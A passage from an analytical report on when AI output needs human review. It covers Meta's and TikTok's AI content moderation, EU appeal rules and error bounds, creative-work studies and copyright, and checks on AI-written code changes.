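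According to heise's *Meta increasingly relies on AI moderation instead of human reviewers* (2026), the Financial Times reported in late June that language models had already replaced about half of all human review requests at Meta. The News International's *Why Meta plans to replace 90% of content moderation with AI* (2026) adds that Meta wanted AI to take over more than 90% of the review work for certain types of content by the end of the year. Some staff complained that the company was moving too fast, had too few measures of performance and was blocking harmless posts. Meta rejected this criticism and denied that it was making the change mainly to save money for its AI investments.

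In July, the New York Times described people who had lost their accounts, including Camille Hanson, who ran an English-teaching business from Portugal with nearly a million followers. *Meta’s AI is deleting accounts* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Meta banned her for fraud and deception, rejected her appeal a week later and told her she could not request another review. More than 60,000 people had signed a petition for human review of appeals. Meta replied that its older tools, not the new ones, had banned all five accounts the newspaper asked about.

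The dispute grew in November, when Meta employees told the Guardian that the new systems remove legitimate posts and struggle with nuance, especially outside English. Heer (2026), in *Meta Insiders Concerned Over A.I. Content Moderation Push*, quotes the newspaper's account of "skeleton teams", some of which had lost half or two-thirds of their staff. In *Meta’s Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken*, Harrison Dupré (2026) reports an employee's claim that even people who know someone at Meta now find it much harder to reach anyone who can help. Meta replied that in its latest tests the new systems made an average of 13% fewer mistakes than people and found 10% more violations.

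### What evidence would decide the dispute

Meta and its critics could both be right. A moderation system can make fewer mistakes on average but more in Amharic or Slovak. The mistakes that remain can also take longer to correct because the people who used to correct them have left.

A 13% improvement is also modest. If human reviewers were wrong in 10% of their removals, the new systems would be wrong in 8.7%. If those systems also removed 10% more posts, the number of wrongful removals would fall by only about 4%. Meta has not explained whether "mistakes" includes missed violations as well as wrongful removals, or how much time the human reviewers in the comparison had for each post.

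The critics have weaker evidence on how common the mistakes are. Employees can see particular failures and staff departures, but not necessarily the overall error rate. The campaign group Repro Uncensored recorded 210 account takedowns on Meta's platforms in 2025 and 657 in the first six months of 2026, according to bdnews24.com's *Meta insiders warn AI moderation push risks sweeping political consequences* (2026). That is about six times as many per month, but some of the increase could come from more people hearing of the group and reporting to it.

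A better test would take a random sample of posts from each language and policy area and have both the new systems and the old human process decide every one. Independent experts would then judge the posts without knowing what each had decided. The results would need to include separate figures for wrongful removals, missed violations and account bans. To test the complaint about staff cuts, Meta would also have to publish how long it took to correct a wrongful removal before and after the cuts.

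Meta's published figures cannot replace this test. Its precision estimate covers decisions by both software and people. It also depends on Meta's own labellers, and small changes in labelling can move such figures. When Meta changed how it trained reviewers in late 2025, the measured share of nudity on Instagram appeared to rise. Meta then announced that it would start using AI to help measure how common violations are. In its next report, Meta credited language models with reducing nudity on Facebook from about 0.1% of content views to below 0.08%. If AI helped with both the removals and the measurement, part of that fall could come from the new way of measuring.

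The Oversight Board may be able to help, since Meta has given it early, confidential access to the new system. In *Meta’s Latest Approach Helps Deliver Content Moderation At Scale*, the Board's co-chairs, Aswad, Carozza and colleagues, welcomed the chance to find more violations and spare reviewers from harmful material. They also asked for regular audits of actual performance, independent oversight and publication of the test results. In October, the Board's *Respecting Human Rights When Using LLMs in Content Moderation* (2026) invited public comments for a report on how companies should use language models, including when a case should go to a person.

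On account bans, the Oversight Board's *Board Upholds Ban in First Accounts Case* says that users should be able to give written reasons for an appeal and learn what part automation played, and that human review should have priority in "edge cases". It also suggests long but temporary suspensions where a permanent ban would be too harsh. Prioritising edge cases has the same weakness as escalation, because a person or system must first recognise them. The software may have classified Hanson's case as ordinary fraud.

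### TikTok and the problem of comparing platforms

TikTok reports even more automation than Meta. According to Trujillo and colleagues, it made about 91% of the decisions it submitted to the EU's public database by fully automated means. In its transparency report for the second half of 2025, TikTok puts the precision of its automated systems at 97.6%, which means that 2.4% of removals were wrong. It also reported about 259 million actions taken on its own initiative under its terms and conditions. If 2.4% of those were wrong, TikTok would have made about 6 million mistakes in the EU in half a year.

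The DSA requires platforms to report precision, the share of posts flagged by the system that actually break the rules, and recall, the share of rule-breaking posts that the system finds. They also report accuracy, the share of all decisions that were right.

| Platform | Precision | Recall | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 96% | 52% | 100% |
| Instagram | 97% | 73% | 100% |
| TikTok | 97.6% | 93.8% | 91.8% |
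| YouTube, excluding ads | 86.4% | 0.15% | 98.9% |

TikTok reports finding a far larger share of rule-breaking posts (recall) than Facebook does, but the two companies probably measured different things. Facebook reports an accuracy of about 100% even though it misses nearly half of rule-breaking posts, which is possible only if almost none of the posts in its calculation broke the rules. TikTok's three figures are consistent only if about 96% of the posts in its calculation broke the rules. TikTok may therefore have calculated its recall from posts that had already been flagged, where rule-breaking posts are easier to find than among everything users upload.

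A platform's own report can also differ from the public database on the same activity. Facebook and Instagram reported extensive automated moderation but marked no database entries as fully automated. YouTube reported about 30 million actions on user content under its own rules, excluding ads, while the database contains 0.17 million. X recorded nearly all its decisions as made without automation and on the day users posted the content, which Trujillo and colleagues consider implausible. X submitted nothing on 52 days, and TikTok submitted nothing on 36. The data therefore can't show how many decisions people made on each platform, or whether platforms with more human review make fewer mistakes.

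### Complaints that a machine may not decide alone

Article 20 of the EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) gives users at least six months to complain about a moderation decision. Under Article 20(6), platforms may not decide these complaints solely by automated means, and qualified staff must supervise the decisions. The rule does not cover the original removal, which a platform may leave to software.

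The word "supervise" is open to interpretation. A person who reads each complaint and can restore the post clearly satisfies the rule. A manager who watches a dashboard while a language model answers thousands of complaints may not, because the words "not solely" suggest that a person has to contribute something to the decision. As with credit scores, a reviewer who confirms everything would be involved only formally.

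The rule matters for people like Hanson, who lived in the EU. If software alone rejected her appeal, that would be hard to reconcile with Article 20(6). She could also have asked an outside body for another review, whatever Meta told her. An American user with the same complaint has no equivalent right under the DSA.

Users have used the complaint system heavily. The European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026) reports that users appealed 165 million decisions and platforms reversed 30% of them. That figure covers only decisions that somebody contested, so it doesn't measure how often platforms are wrong overall. Suppose a platform removes 10,000 posts, 500 of them wrongly. Half of the 500 wronged users complain, and so do 6% of the other 9,500. If the platform then decides every complaint correctly, it reverses 250 of 820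 decisions, or about 30%, although only 5% of its removals were wrong. A platform with a much higher error rate could have the same reversal rate if most wronged users didn't complain.

The outside bodies see even more unusual cases, because users who reach them have usually lost once already. The largest set of results comes from Appeals Centre Europe's *Transparency Report*, which covers April 2025 to March 2026. The centre's staff check whether a decision on Facebook, Instagram, TikTok or YouTube followed the platform's own rules.

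| Type of dispute | Share overturned after the Centre saw the content |
|---|---|
| Content the platform removed | 52% |
| Content the platform left up | 63% |
| Suspended accounts | 35% |
| All disputes | 59% |

These shares come from the roughly 2,900 disputes in which the Centre could see the content. In another 7,400, or 72% of all its decisions, the platform did not supply the content and the Centre decided for the user by default. Including the defaults would raise the share overturned to 88%, but a default doesn't show whether the platform was right.

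The Centre's rates of disagreement were highest for posts that platforms left up. It disagreed with TikTok in 83% of cases about reported hate speech and with Facebook in 61%. These rates partly reflect who complained, since three civil society organisations brought over 1,000 of the disputes about content left up and presumably chose clear examples. Still, as with the threats against the journalist, a person approving removals could not have caught any of these posts.

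Account bans get the least outside review. Meta supplied the content in fewer than 100 of more than 4,600 eligible disputes about suspended Facebook and Instagram accounts. Platforms sometimes said they could not find the post that had led to the ban. If that is true, their own appeal staff may not have been able to see it either, and a reviewer who cannot see the post has no basis for disagreeing with the software. Platforms could fix this by saving the evidence for each ban when they impose it.

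### Appeals as a lower limit on errors

The reversal rate is a poor estimate of the error rate, but the number of reversals can still prove that a platform missed a target. Agarwal, Sohi and Cornelison (2026) show this mathematically in *Accounting for Trust and Safety*. All three work at Meta, but the paper uses invented figures and reports no results from the company.

Suppose a platform makes D removals, of which an unknown number F are wrong, and reverses R of them on appeal. If every reversal corrects a real mistake, the mistakes include at least those R cases, so

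F / D ≥ R / D

In the paper's example, a platform has declared in advance that no more than 3% of its removals will be wrong. It makes a million removals and reverses 47,000 of them, so at least 4.7% were wrong and the platform has missed its target.

The 4.7% lower limit holds no matter who chose to appeal. If only angry or well-informed users appeal, other mistakes go uncounted and the true error rate is higher, which makes the limit less informative. The rate can't be lower, because the 47,000 mistakes happened regardless of how they were found.

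Some reversals may not correct real mistakes, for example if a reviewer restores a post out of goodwill. If a share e of reversals is of this kind, the limit becomes

F / D ≥ (1 − e)R / D

The platform would still have missed its 3% target unless e were above 1 − 30,000/47,000, or 36.2%. To claim that it met the target, it would have to argue that it should have rejected more than a third of the appeals it granted.

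The platform knows it has missed the target once it has reversed 30,000 removals, about 64% of the eventual 47,000, so it doesn't have to wait for every appeal. A similar count of posts it wrongly left up puts an upper limit on its recall. If the platform makes a million removals and later confirms from user reports that it missed 140,000 violations, its recall is at most 1,000,000/1,140,000, or about 88%.

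The calculation must count only reversals of the same million removals, so a January reversal of a December removal belongs with December's figures. The person deciding the appeal must also apply the same rules to the same evidence. Meta's public figures would not be enough, because the hateful conduct page of its *Community Standards Enforcement Report* says that posts can return after an appeal or because Meta found the problem itself.

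A low number of reversals does not show that the original decisions were right, since users may not have known how to appeal. The platform can also lower the number by rejecting good appeals. Appeals give less protection to groups that file fewer of them, and Agarwal and colleagues warn against treating them as evidence that moderation is fair to different groups.

An analyst who wants to know whether moderation quality is acceptable should compare it with a fixed target, not with a limit taken from an audit. To set such a limit, the analyst would estimate the error rate from a sample and raise an alarm if reversals exceed the upper end of the margin of error. But when moderation gets worse, a sound audit finds more errors and the limit rises too, so the alarm will almost never sound, however bad the moderation is. If it does, the most likely explanation is a fault in the audit or the records.

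Current European rules don't require platforms to set accuracy targets for their automated systems. The Digital Services Act (DSA) requires them to publish how accurate those systems were, but doesn't define accuracy. A platform can therefore report the share of decisions not overturned on appeal, and could raise that share by granting fewer appeals. Meta's 91% is also a result, and Meta has not published its target.

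Another reason to keep people on appeals is that if the model that removed a post also decides the appeal, it will probably repeat any misreading, and the mistake will never appear among the reversals. A human reviewer with the same training and rulebook may repeat it too, but is less likely to share all of the model's blind spots.

### Reports of child abuse material

In most content moderation, a human reviewer adds value by judging better than the software or by hearing complaints. With child abuse material, whether a person has viewed a file can also change what the police are allowed to do with it.

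US law requires platforms to report any child sexual abuse material they find to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC), which passes reports to the police. Software finds many of these files by turning each file into a short code called a hash and comparing it with the hashes of known files. Identical files have identical hashes, so nobody has to look at the file to find a match.

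In *United States v. Wilson* (2021), Google's software matched four files in a man's email to images that Google employees had previously identified as child abuse material. Google reported the files without any employee opening them. A police officer then opened them without a warrant. The Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit, which covers California and other western states, held that this was an unlawful search.

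The US Constitution restricts searches by the government but not by private companies. Police may repeat a company's search but generally need a warrant to go further. Google's software had only established that the man's files matched known images, and no one at Google had checked what his files showed. The officer learned exactly what they showed by opening them. A Google employee had once looked at matching images from elsewhere, but that made no difference. The Fifth and Sixth Circuits had allowed police to open files in similar cases, so the legal effect of human viewing depends partly on where a case arises.

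If someone at the company opens a file before reporting it, the police may not need a warrant to look at it. This human check probably adds little accuracy when the file exactly matches a known image, but it may add a great deal when the image is new. For example, software might flag a photograph that a parent took of a child's rash to send to a doctor, and a mistaken report could lead the police to investigate the parent.

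Volume is less of an obstacle here than for removals. In the last quarter of 2025, Facebook, Instagram and Threads sent NCMEC over 2.6 million reports, more than 2 million of them about photos or videos that users had shared. If each of those 2 million reports contained one file and took 30 seconds to check, about 43 full-time reviewers could check them all, though each reviewer would see about 720 files a day.

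It is unclear whether Meta's promise about law enforcement covers these reports, since they go to NCMEC first. A sensible compromise would be for reviewers to view new images and cases where a child may be in immediate danger, and for police to seek a warrant when a report concerns only an exact copy of a known file. This would slow the police somewhat but spare reviewers from viewing most of the 2 million files.

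### The harm that viewing does to moderators

Moderators can develop lasting psychological problems from watching abuse and violence for a living. In 2020, Facebook agreed to pay $52 million to American moderators who said the work had damaged their mental health. Harrison Dupré notes that Meta has also outsourced moderation to poorly paid workers in Kenya, so the people most exposed to this material have often had the least support.

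Decisions about when to require human review should take this harm into account, along with wages and delay. It gives platforms a good reason to automate the "repetitive reviews of graphic content" that Meta mentioned in March. If software already recognises a beheading video reliably, having a person confirm another copy harms the reviewer and protects almost nobody's speech.

Heer quotes the journalist Charles Arthur on the resulting dilemma: critics object both when people suffer from doing this work and when AI takes it over and jobs and accountability disappear. The choice is less stark because platforms need human judgement on only a small share of graphic posts. By the rule of three, if reviewers check about 3,000 decisions in one category and find no errors, the platform can be 95% confident that the error rate there is below 0.1%. Those checks are still unpleasant, but they involve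 far less work than approving every removal.

Automation can also make the job worse for the remaining reviewers, because if software handles the obvious cases, they may spend the whole day on the most disturbing or ambiguous ones. A platform can limit the harm by capping how much graphic material each person sees, blurring images until the reviewer needs the detail, and paying for counselling. These measures slow the work down, so they will be harder to maintain if a company halves its review teams, unless the number of difficult cases also falls.

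## Creative work

A content moderator can compare a post with a written rule, but an art director choosing between two good posters has no right answer, so the error rate p has no meaning for matters of taste. It does apply to facts, rights, safety and house rules. An invented quotation, an illustration copied from a photographer's work and a recipe that would make somebody ill are all wrong whatever the reader's taste. A publisher can estimate p for each kind of fault by sampling AI drafts and counting the faults.

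The publisher can only measure taste as preference, for example by counting clicks or asking potential customers. AI judges are a poor substitute for people. *Creativity Benchmark* (2025), a test of models on marketing tasks for 100 brands, found that their preferences were stable but did not reliably match people's.

### Choosing a draft and approving a release

Creative work usually involves two separate decisions. The creator chooses among drafts, and the publisher later decides whether the finished piece can go out.

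| | Creator's choice among drafts | Publisher's release check |
|---|---|---|
| Question | Which version is best? | Is there a reason not to publish this one? |
| Can catch | Dull or clumsy versions, and versions that ignore the brief | Invented facts, copied material, unsafe advice, breaches of house rules |
| Likely to miss | A false claim that appears in every draft | A better version that the creator threw away |

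Only the release check is an approval gate in the strict sense. The value of choosing among drafts depends on how much the drafts differ and how well the chooser can rank them. If quality and the chooser's scores both follow bell curves, picking the top-scoring of n drafts instead of a random one gains, on average,

gain = r × σ × m(n)

Here σ is the standard deviation of quality among the drafts, r is the correlation between the chooser's scores and true quality, and m(n) is the average maximum of n draws from a standard normal distribution, which is about 1.03 for four drafts and 1.54 for ten. Going from four drafts to ten therefore increases the gain by about half, while doubling r doubles it.

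Even the best choice among AI drafts gains little when the drafts are nearly identical. *Expertise elevates AI usage* (2025) describes an experiment in which professional artists and laypeople picked one of four AI images after each attempt. The four images varied too little to reveal much difference in selection skill.

The chooser's r can also be lower among the options for a single task than it is overall. Landesberg (2026), in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, tested an AI judge on 5,000 prompts with four chatbot answers each. Its scores had a correlation of 0.47 with the reference labels overall, but only 0.27 among answers to the same prompt. Choosing by its scores achieved 21% of the improvement that perfect selection would have made over a random choice. Many of the scores were tied, which left the judge unable to choose between those answers. In a separate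 test with two answers per prompt, comparing them directly raised the share from 21% to 61%. A team picking a slogan could try comparing two candidates side by side instead of marking each out of ten, though the test did not use human judges or focus on creative work.

People who choose from a grid of designs tend to pick the middle. *Central Tendency Bias in Human Selection of AI-Generated Design Variations* (Chen and Jiao, 2026) describes an experiment in which 50 people saw sets of eight posters, ranging from sparse to busy, and picked their favourite from each set. Two posters in each set counted as central, so random choice would have selected one of them 25% of the time. People picked a central poster 56% of the time when the posters varied widely and 34% when they were similar. The 34% figure is hard to interpret because the similar sets contained other central posters that the researchers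 did not count. The researchers made the posters by hand to control how much they varied.

Choosing the middle poster isn't a mistake if people really prefer it. But a company that asks an AI for eight varied designs because it wants something unusual may still end up with the safest one. Chen and Jiao suggest showing a few designs at a time but did not test this.

Good judgement of AI drafts may not lead to better finished work either. *Collective creativity in hybrid societies* (Youngblood, Mudd and colleagues, 2026) reviews a study in which students rated an AI's design proposals and then revised their own designs. Students with more expertise and creative ability made better revisions, but those who judged the AI's ideas more accurately did not. The paper also cites a study of collaborative coding in which replacing a human selector with an AI one did not worsen the results as long as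 a person still wrote the instructions.

### Where a person improves the work

A person can also write the brief or revise the text. *What Is the Role for Humans in Creative Writing?* (Li, Hu and colleagues, 2026) compared these roles by passing short stories along a chain. One contributor planned the story, the next wrote it, and others then reviewed and revised it twice. Some chains used only people and some used only GPT-4 Turbo. In the rest, people took one role and the model did everything else. Independent raters scored the stories' creativity from 1 to 7. The researchers measured diversity as one minus the average similarity between stories written from the same prompt.

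The all-AI stories scored higher for creativity than the all-human ones (5.10 against 4.35), but they were much more alike, with a diversity of 0.19 against 0.53. Giving people one role in an AI chain had very different effects on diversity:

| What people did | Diversity of the finished stories |
|---|---|
| Planned the story | 0.36 |
| Wrote the first draft | 0.28 |
| Commented on drafts | 0.21 |
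| Revised the text | 0.40 |

Commenting on drafts was the role most like that of an approver who sends work back with notes. Commenters made no clear difference to diversity, because the AI that revised the story used little of their advice. People who revised the text themselves added the most diversity. Their stories had the lowest average creativity score of the four groups (4.54) and the stories that people only commented on had the highest (5.33), but the differences in creativity between the four groups were small enough to be due to chance.

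Li and colleagues favour human planning as the best compromise because it kept creativity close to the all-AI level and the AI preserved most of the human plot. They also found that people in the all-human chains more often removed or transformed parts of the plot, while AI in the all-AI chains mostly reworded or elaborated on what was there.

Li's experiment used an old model and online recruits who had about 15 minutes each, so professional writers might get different results. The commenters also could not refuse to publish a story, which is an approver's main power. *Generative AI and Creativity* (2025), a meta-analysis, found no significant overall difference in creativity between people and AI, but a clear advantage for people in creative writing.

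In *Dynamics of Collective Diversity in Human-AI Co-Creation for Creative Tasks*, Nguyen, Tschiatschek and colleagues (2026) asked people for very short stories and for scientific hypotheses about questions such as why stars might be disappearing from the sky. Work was more varied when AI supplied the ideas and a person wrote the answer than when a person supplied the ideas and AI wrote it. In Li's experiment, by contrast, planning added more diversity than writing, but AI revised the human draft twice, whereas Nguyen's participants wrote the final version. Both results suggest that more of a person's contribution remains when no AI rewrites the text afterwards.

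A brief is harder to judge than a finished piece because nobody yet knows how the idea will turn out. *The Ideation-Execution Gap* (2025) compared research ideas from people and AI after researchers had carried them out. Human ideas scored higher on measures such as excitement and soundness when the analysis treated all 181 reviews as independent, but no difference was significant when it averaged the reviews for each of the 43 ideas. The reviewers therefore did not clearly favour either source, even after seeing the results.

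### Advertisements made with an AI partner

The largest of these experiments also tested the finished work on the public. Ju and Aral (2025), in *Collaborating with AI Agents*, assigned 2,234 people to work with either another person or an AI agent on advertisements for a think tank's annual report. The agent, based on GPT-4o, could chat, write and edit text, and choose or generate images. Only people could submit advertisements, so a person had to release each of the 11,024.

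People working with AI each produced 50% more advertisements than people working in human pairs. Raters scored their text about 0.3 points higher on a seven-point scale and their images about 0.1 points lower. Their advertisements also resembled one another more. The approval rules may explain some of the difference in output, because both members of a human pair had to confirm each submission, while a person working with AI could submit alone. The experiment did not include people working by themselves, so it does not show how much the AI added to what one person could do.

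Ju and Aral then ran about 2,000 of the advertisements on X, where users saw them 4.9 million times. The two kinds of team performed about equally well. Better text seemed to help, as each extra point for text quality went with about 3.5% more clicks. Only 0.14% of views led to a click, so this was about 49 more clicks per million views.

Participants left 58% of the text work to the AI, compared with 50% when their partner was human. Those who left more to the AI tended to have better text but less varied advertisements. Requiring human approval before release did not prevent the weaker images or the lack of variety. It may have stopped some bad advertisements, but the number is unknown because the study had no group in which the AI could submit on its own.

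These results fit the earlier meta-analysis, in which working with AI seemed to help on creation tasks, but the gain could have been due to chance. They also suggest dividing the work by skill, for example with AI drafting the text and people choosing the pictures. Image models have changed a lot since the teams made these advertisements in October 2024, so a company would need to test that division again.

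### Sameness across many works

Doshi and Hauser (2024) gave some writers story ideas from GPT-4 and had others work alone. Readers rated the stories written with AI ideas as more creative, but those stories were also more similar to one another. *Individual Gain, Collective Loss* (2026) cites similar findings for brainstorming and essays. In the essay studies, a human text added about two to eight times as much variety to the collection as a GPT-4 text.

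Reviewing each work on its own cannot reveal that many works are alike. Youngblood and colleagues distinguish novelty, which is how far a single work departs from earlier ones, from diversity, which is how much the works in a set differ from each other. They cite a study in which people had to invent a toy using a brick and a fan. Nine people who used ChatGPT each came up with the name "Build-a-Breeze Castle" independently. Nine editors who each saw one of these proposals could reasonably have approved it, and only someone who saw several together would have noticed the repetition.

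Sameness is also easy to miss in a small trial. Nguyen and colleagues measure diversity as the average difference between two randomly chosen works. If a share x of people use the same AI, this is

D(x) = (1 − x)²·D_H + x²·D_A + 2x(1 − x)·D_HA

A publisher could run a successful trial of an AI tool with a few writers and notice only after giving it to everyone that their works have become more alike. Suppose the average difference between two works is 0.2 if both were made with AI and 0.6 otherwise. If a fifth of the writers use the AI, diversity, measured as the average difference across all pairs of works, falls only to about 0.58, because few pairs consist of two AI-assisted works. It falls to 0.5 if half the writers use the AI and to 0.2 if all of them do.

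Diversity can even rise at first if AI-assisted works differ enough from the others, and several curves in Nguyen's study peaked at partial use. The researchers simulated these levels of use by mixing works from separate groups, but real writers might also read and imitate each other.

Later work suggests that publishers can reduce the problem. In *AI and Its Impact on Creativity and Diversity*, Terwiesch, Meincke and colleagues (2026) compared 200 student ideas for products costing up to $50 with 200 from GPT-4. College-age raters said how likely they would be to buy each product, and 35 of the 40 highest-rated ideas came from GPT-4. But GPT-4's ideas were about twice as similar to each other as the students', and the researchers also found lower diversity in data from three earlier studies. Some later models produced much more diverse ideas, though one, o3-mini, kept proposing desk organisers.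 A mixture of ideas from four companies' models had a diversity of 0.763, almost the same as the students' 0.773. All these models date from 2025 or earlier, so the figures are weak evidence about the leading models of late 2026.

Sameness can have causes other than AI. Youngblood and colleagues report that the variety of opening moves in the board game Go had been falling since the early 1980s, long before AI could beat the best players. A company may also want its advertisements to look alike. A magazine that wants variety needs a specific check for it, such as laying out six months of covers together or having software compare each new story with recent ones. The editor could then ask for changes to the brief, since rejecting a single story wouldn't make later ones more varied.

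### Why approval does not make someone an author

In the United States, approving an AI-generated picture does not by itself give a company copyright in it. In the second part of its report *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence* (January 2025), the US Copyright Office concluded that prompts alone do not give users enough control over how current systems express an idea, however often they revise the prompt. According to the Office, copyright can protect a person's own work that remains visible in the output, such as a drawing they gave the AI to develop. It can also protect their creative selection or arrangement of AI material and their creative changes to it.

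A federal appeals court ruled in March 2025 that US copyright law requires a human author. The case, *Thaler v. Perlmutter*, began after the computer scientist Stephen Thaler applied to register the copyright in a picture and named his AI system as its only author. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case in March 2026, which left the ruling in place. The appeals court did not decide how much a person who uses AI as a tool must contribute to count as the author.

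The Office's decisions on individual works show more clearly where that line falls. In 2023 it protected the text of the comic book *Zarya of the Dawn* and the arrangement of its pictures and words, but not the individual pictures, which came from the image generator Midjourney. The Office refused to register Jason Allen's *Théâtre D'opéra Spatial*, although Allen had used at least 624 prompts, because he would not exclude the AI-generated parts from the claim. But in January 2025 it registered *A Single Piece of American Cheese*, whose maker had repeatedly selected parts of an image and had AI regenerate them. The registration covers the human selection and arrangement of the resulting parts.

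An approver who only says yes does none of these things. Approval does not change the picture, so the picture contains nothing that the approver expressed. A gallery owner who accepts a photograph for an exhibition does not become its photographer. Picking one of four AI images is also unlikely to be enough for copyright. Picking 40 out of 400 and arranging them into a book could be, but the copyright would cover only the selection and arrangement, so a competitor could still copy a single picture.

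A publisher that wants copyright protection should therefore keep sketches, drafts and a record of human edits. A log of who approved the piece and when is evidence only that someone took responsibility for releasing it. Other countries may grant protection more readily. In 2023, the Beijing Internet Court protected an AI-generated image because of its user's choices of prompts and settings.

The release check still has to cover other people's rights, because a publisher that has no copyright in an AI illustration can still be liable if the illustration copies someone else's.

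### The invented books in the *Chicago Sun-Times*

In May 2025, the *Chicago Sun-Times* distributed a summer supplement that recommended 15 books. Ten of the books did not exist, but the list credited them to real authors. It named Isabel Allende, for example, as the author of a novel called *Tidewater Dreams*. A freelance writer had used AI to compile the list and later admitted he had not checked it. The supplement came from King Features, a company that sells content to newspapers, and also appeared in *The Philadelphia Inquirer*.

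The *Sun-Times* relied on the supplier for the list, the supplier relied on a freelancer, and the freelancer relied on the AI. King Features had a policy against using AI to create content, but a policy cannot stop a text until somebody reads it. The *Sun-Times* editors did not review the supplement, and the newspaper's owner said it had assumed the supplier had an editorial process.

An editor who looked up one title at random would have had a two in three chance of finding an invented book, and checking three titles would have raised that to about 98%. The failure is therefore weak evidence about how well people detect AI errors, because apparently nobody at the newspaper checked.

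### The missing oversight at Politico

According to Press Gazette, a union contract at the news organisation Politico required human oversight of AI. It also required the company to give 60 days' notice and bargain in good faith before introducing AI tools that would materially affect journalists' duties or could lead to layoffs.

In November 2025, an arbitrator found that Politico had launched two AI products without meeting these requirements. One published live summaries during the 2024 Democratic National Convention and the vice-presidential debate, and the other built reports for paying subscribers, according to NewsGuild's *POLITICO journalists win landmark arbitration on AI protections* (2025), a union press release. NABET-CWA's *NewsGuild-CWA Journalists Win Historic Victory Against AI Misuse* says that the arbitrator found breaches of both the notice and oversight requirements.

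The design of the products may help explain the missing check. A live summary loses much of its value if it waits for an editor, and a subscriber who requests a report probably expects it at once. Politico could have had an editor approve each summary, with a delay of a few minutes, or offered subscribers a tool that only found existing articles. Those options would have made the products slower or more limited, but the company had agreed to oversight.

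The contract let the journalists object, but the process was slow. NewsGuild says that they filed their first grievances in August 2024, and the ruling came 15 months later. By then, readers had already seen the convention summaries. The union says that Politico has since agreed to shut down both tools. Most of the published detail comes from the union, which won the case, though Politico's leaders told the press that they respected the decision.

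### Whether every release needs approval

The best argument for requiring human approval of every piece is that the publisher is responsible for everything it publishes. A reader who finds an invented quotation will not care that it appeared in a minor article. A universal rule is also easy to follow, whereas exceptions depend on someone recognising which pieces are risky. The *Sun-Times* summer reading list, which included invented books, probably looked low-risk before it was published.

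The argument against having a person approve every piece is that many differ only trivially from something a person has already approved. Suppose a designer approves an advertisement and software produces 500 versions of it in different sizes. Checking each for 30 seconds at $30 an hour would cost $125. If 1% of the versions are badly cropped, each bad crop costs the company $10, and the reviewer catches 80% of them, the check saves only $40. The reviewer would also have to look through 500 versions among which only five are bad, and such work causes approval fatigue.

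These figures apply only if a bad crop does no harm beyond looking ugly. If a bad crop could cut the repayment terms off a loan advertisement and cost the lender $2,000, the same check would save $8,000. Software could probably do that check more cheaply by confirming that the required text is still inside the frame. A translated advertisement is riskier than a resized one because translation can change its meaning, so someone who reads the language should approve it.

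*When Does AI Augment Work?* (Wu, Ziems and colleagues, 2026) suggests delegating more to AI when a qualified person can easily inspect the output, when someone can correct errors before they do serious harm, and when the stakes are limited. A resized advertisement on a website usually meets all three conditions. The same advertisement printed on 50,000 leaflets does not meet the second condition. A magazine article about a drug may fail all three unless the editor has the sources and enough time to read them.

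A publisher can therefore take responsibility for every piece without having a person read each one. A named person could approve the original and the changes software may make to it. Any version with a new claim, quotation, person or picture would go back to the approver, and someone would check a sample of the rest. Most posts on a company's account make some new claim, so the approver would have to read most of them before they go out. Reading a post takes a few seconds, and a post can spread before anyone deletes it. The 61% of executives in Zapier's survey who would accept an unannounced AI post on the company's account might still find this rule too strict.

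Some markets require little approval before release. Youngblood and colleagues cite research on Amazon, where the number of new books roughly tripled as AI-assisted writing spread. Average quality fell, but there were so many more moderately good books that the estimated value to readers rose by about 7%. Readers can judge novels for themselves, since a dull one wastes a few dollars and an evening. They are much less able to check a guide to edible mushrooms, which needs an expert's approval however little it cost to write.

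Exempting small pieces from human work can also deprive junior staff of training, an effect that the calculation for a single advertisement leaves out. Wu and colleagues warn that the routine tasks easiest to hand to AI are often the ones through which junior staff learn to judge quality and catch failures. A junior designer who has never fixed a bad crop may not notice one on a major campaign. An agency that automates its small jobs will have to train its future approvers another way, for example by having them produce some of the variants themselves.

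## Quality control

Quality control means checking output against a stated standard. If a drawing requires a bolt to be 10 millimetres wide, give or take 0.1, an inspector can reject one that measures 10.3 without asking for anyone's opinion. This makes errors easier to count than in most creative work.

A written standard lets machines do part of the checking before a person looks. The faults that remain are often ones the standard doesn't cover. For example, a payroll program can pass all its tests and still deduct the wrong tax if whoever wrote the tests misread the tax rules.

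### The checks on an AI-written code change

Suppose an AI agent changes how an online shop calculates discounts. A careful team puts the change through several checks:

1. **Automatic tests** run the program on examples with known answers, such as a 10% discount on a $50 order. They take minutes, but they cover only the situations that somebody thought of. If the agent also wrote the tests, it may have misunderstood the discount in both places.
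2. **A second model** reads the change and comments on likely faults. It might notice that the code fails when a basket is empty, even though no test covers that case.
3. **A person** approves the change. They may know something that appears nowhere in the code, for example that the shop has promised never to combine two discounts.
4. **A staged release** gives the new version to a small share of customers first, while the team watches for errors and complaints.
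5. **A rollback** restores the previous version if something goes wrong.

The last two checks reduce the loss from an error (L), which makes human approval less valuable. Suppose a faulty discount costs $10,000 before anyone notices, a review costs $20, and the reviewer catches half of such faults and never rejects a sound change. By the earlier formula, approval is worth its cost if more than 0.4% of changes contain such a fault. If the team first releases the change to 1% of customers and notices the fault then, the loss falls to $100 and the threshold rises to 40%.

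A rollback restores the old code, but it doesn't bring back customer records that the new code deleted or make a password it exposed secret again. A person's approval is much more useful for changes that could cause either problem.

Human reviewers often rely on AI too. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) found that 79% of developers had used AI to understand a proposed change or guide their review, and 25% had used it to decide which parts of the change to focus on. Most said they check whether an AI reviewer's comments are valid. But reviewers who examine only the parts an AI flags may miss problems elsewhere in the change.

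### A company that doubled its output

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studies 802 developers at a software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a goal of using AI to double the number of code changes per engineer. The company reached the goal ten months later, when about 90% of changes were labeled as AI-authored.

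| Measure | Before | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Changes per active developer per month | 21.2 | 44.3 |
| Changes that any person reviewed | 89% | 68% |
| Changes that an AI tool reviewed | about 19% | about 84% |
| Changes on which a human reviewer commented | about 39% | about 21% |

The number of changes roughly tripled, while the number of people reviewing them grew by only half. The share of changes that no person reviewed rose from 11% to 32%, so the number of changes without human review grew to about nine times what it had been.

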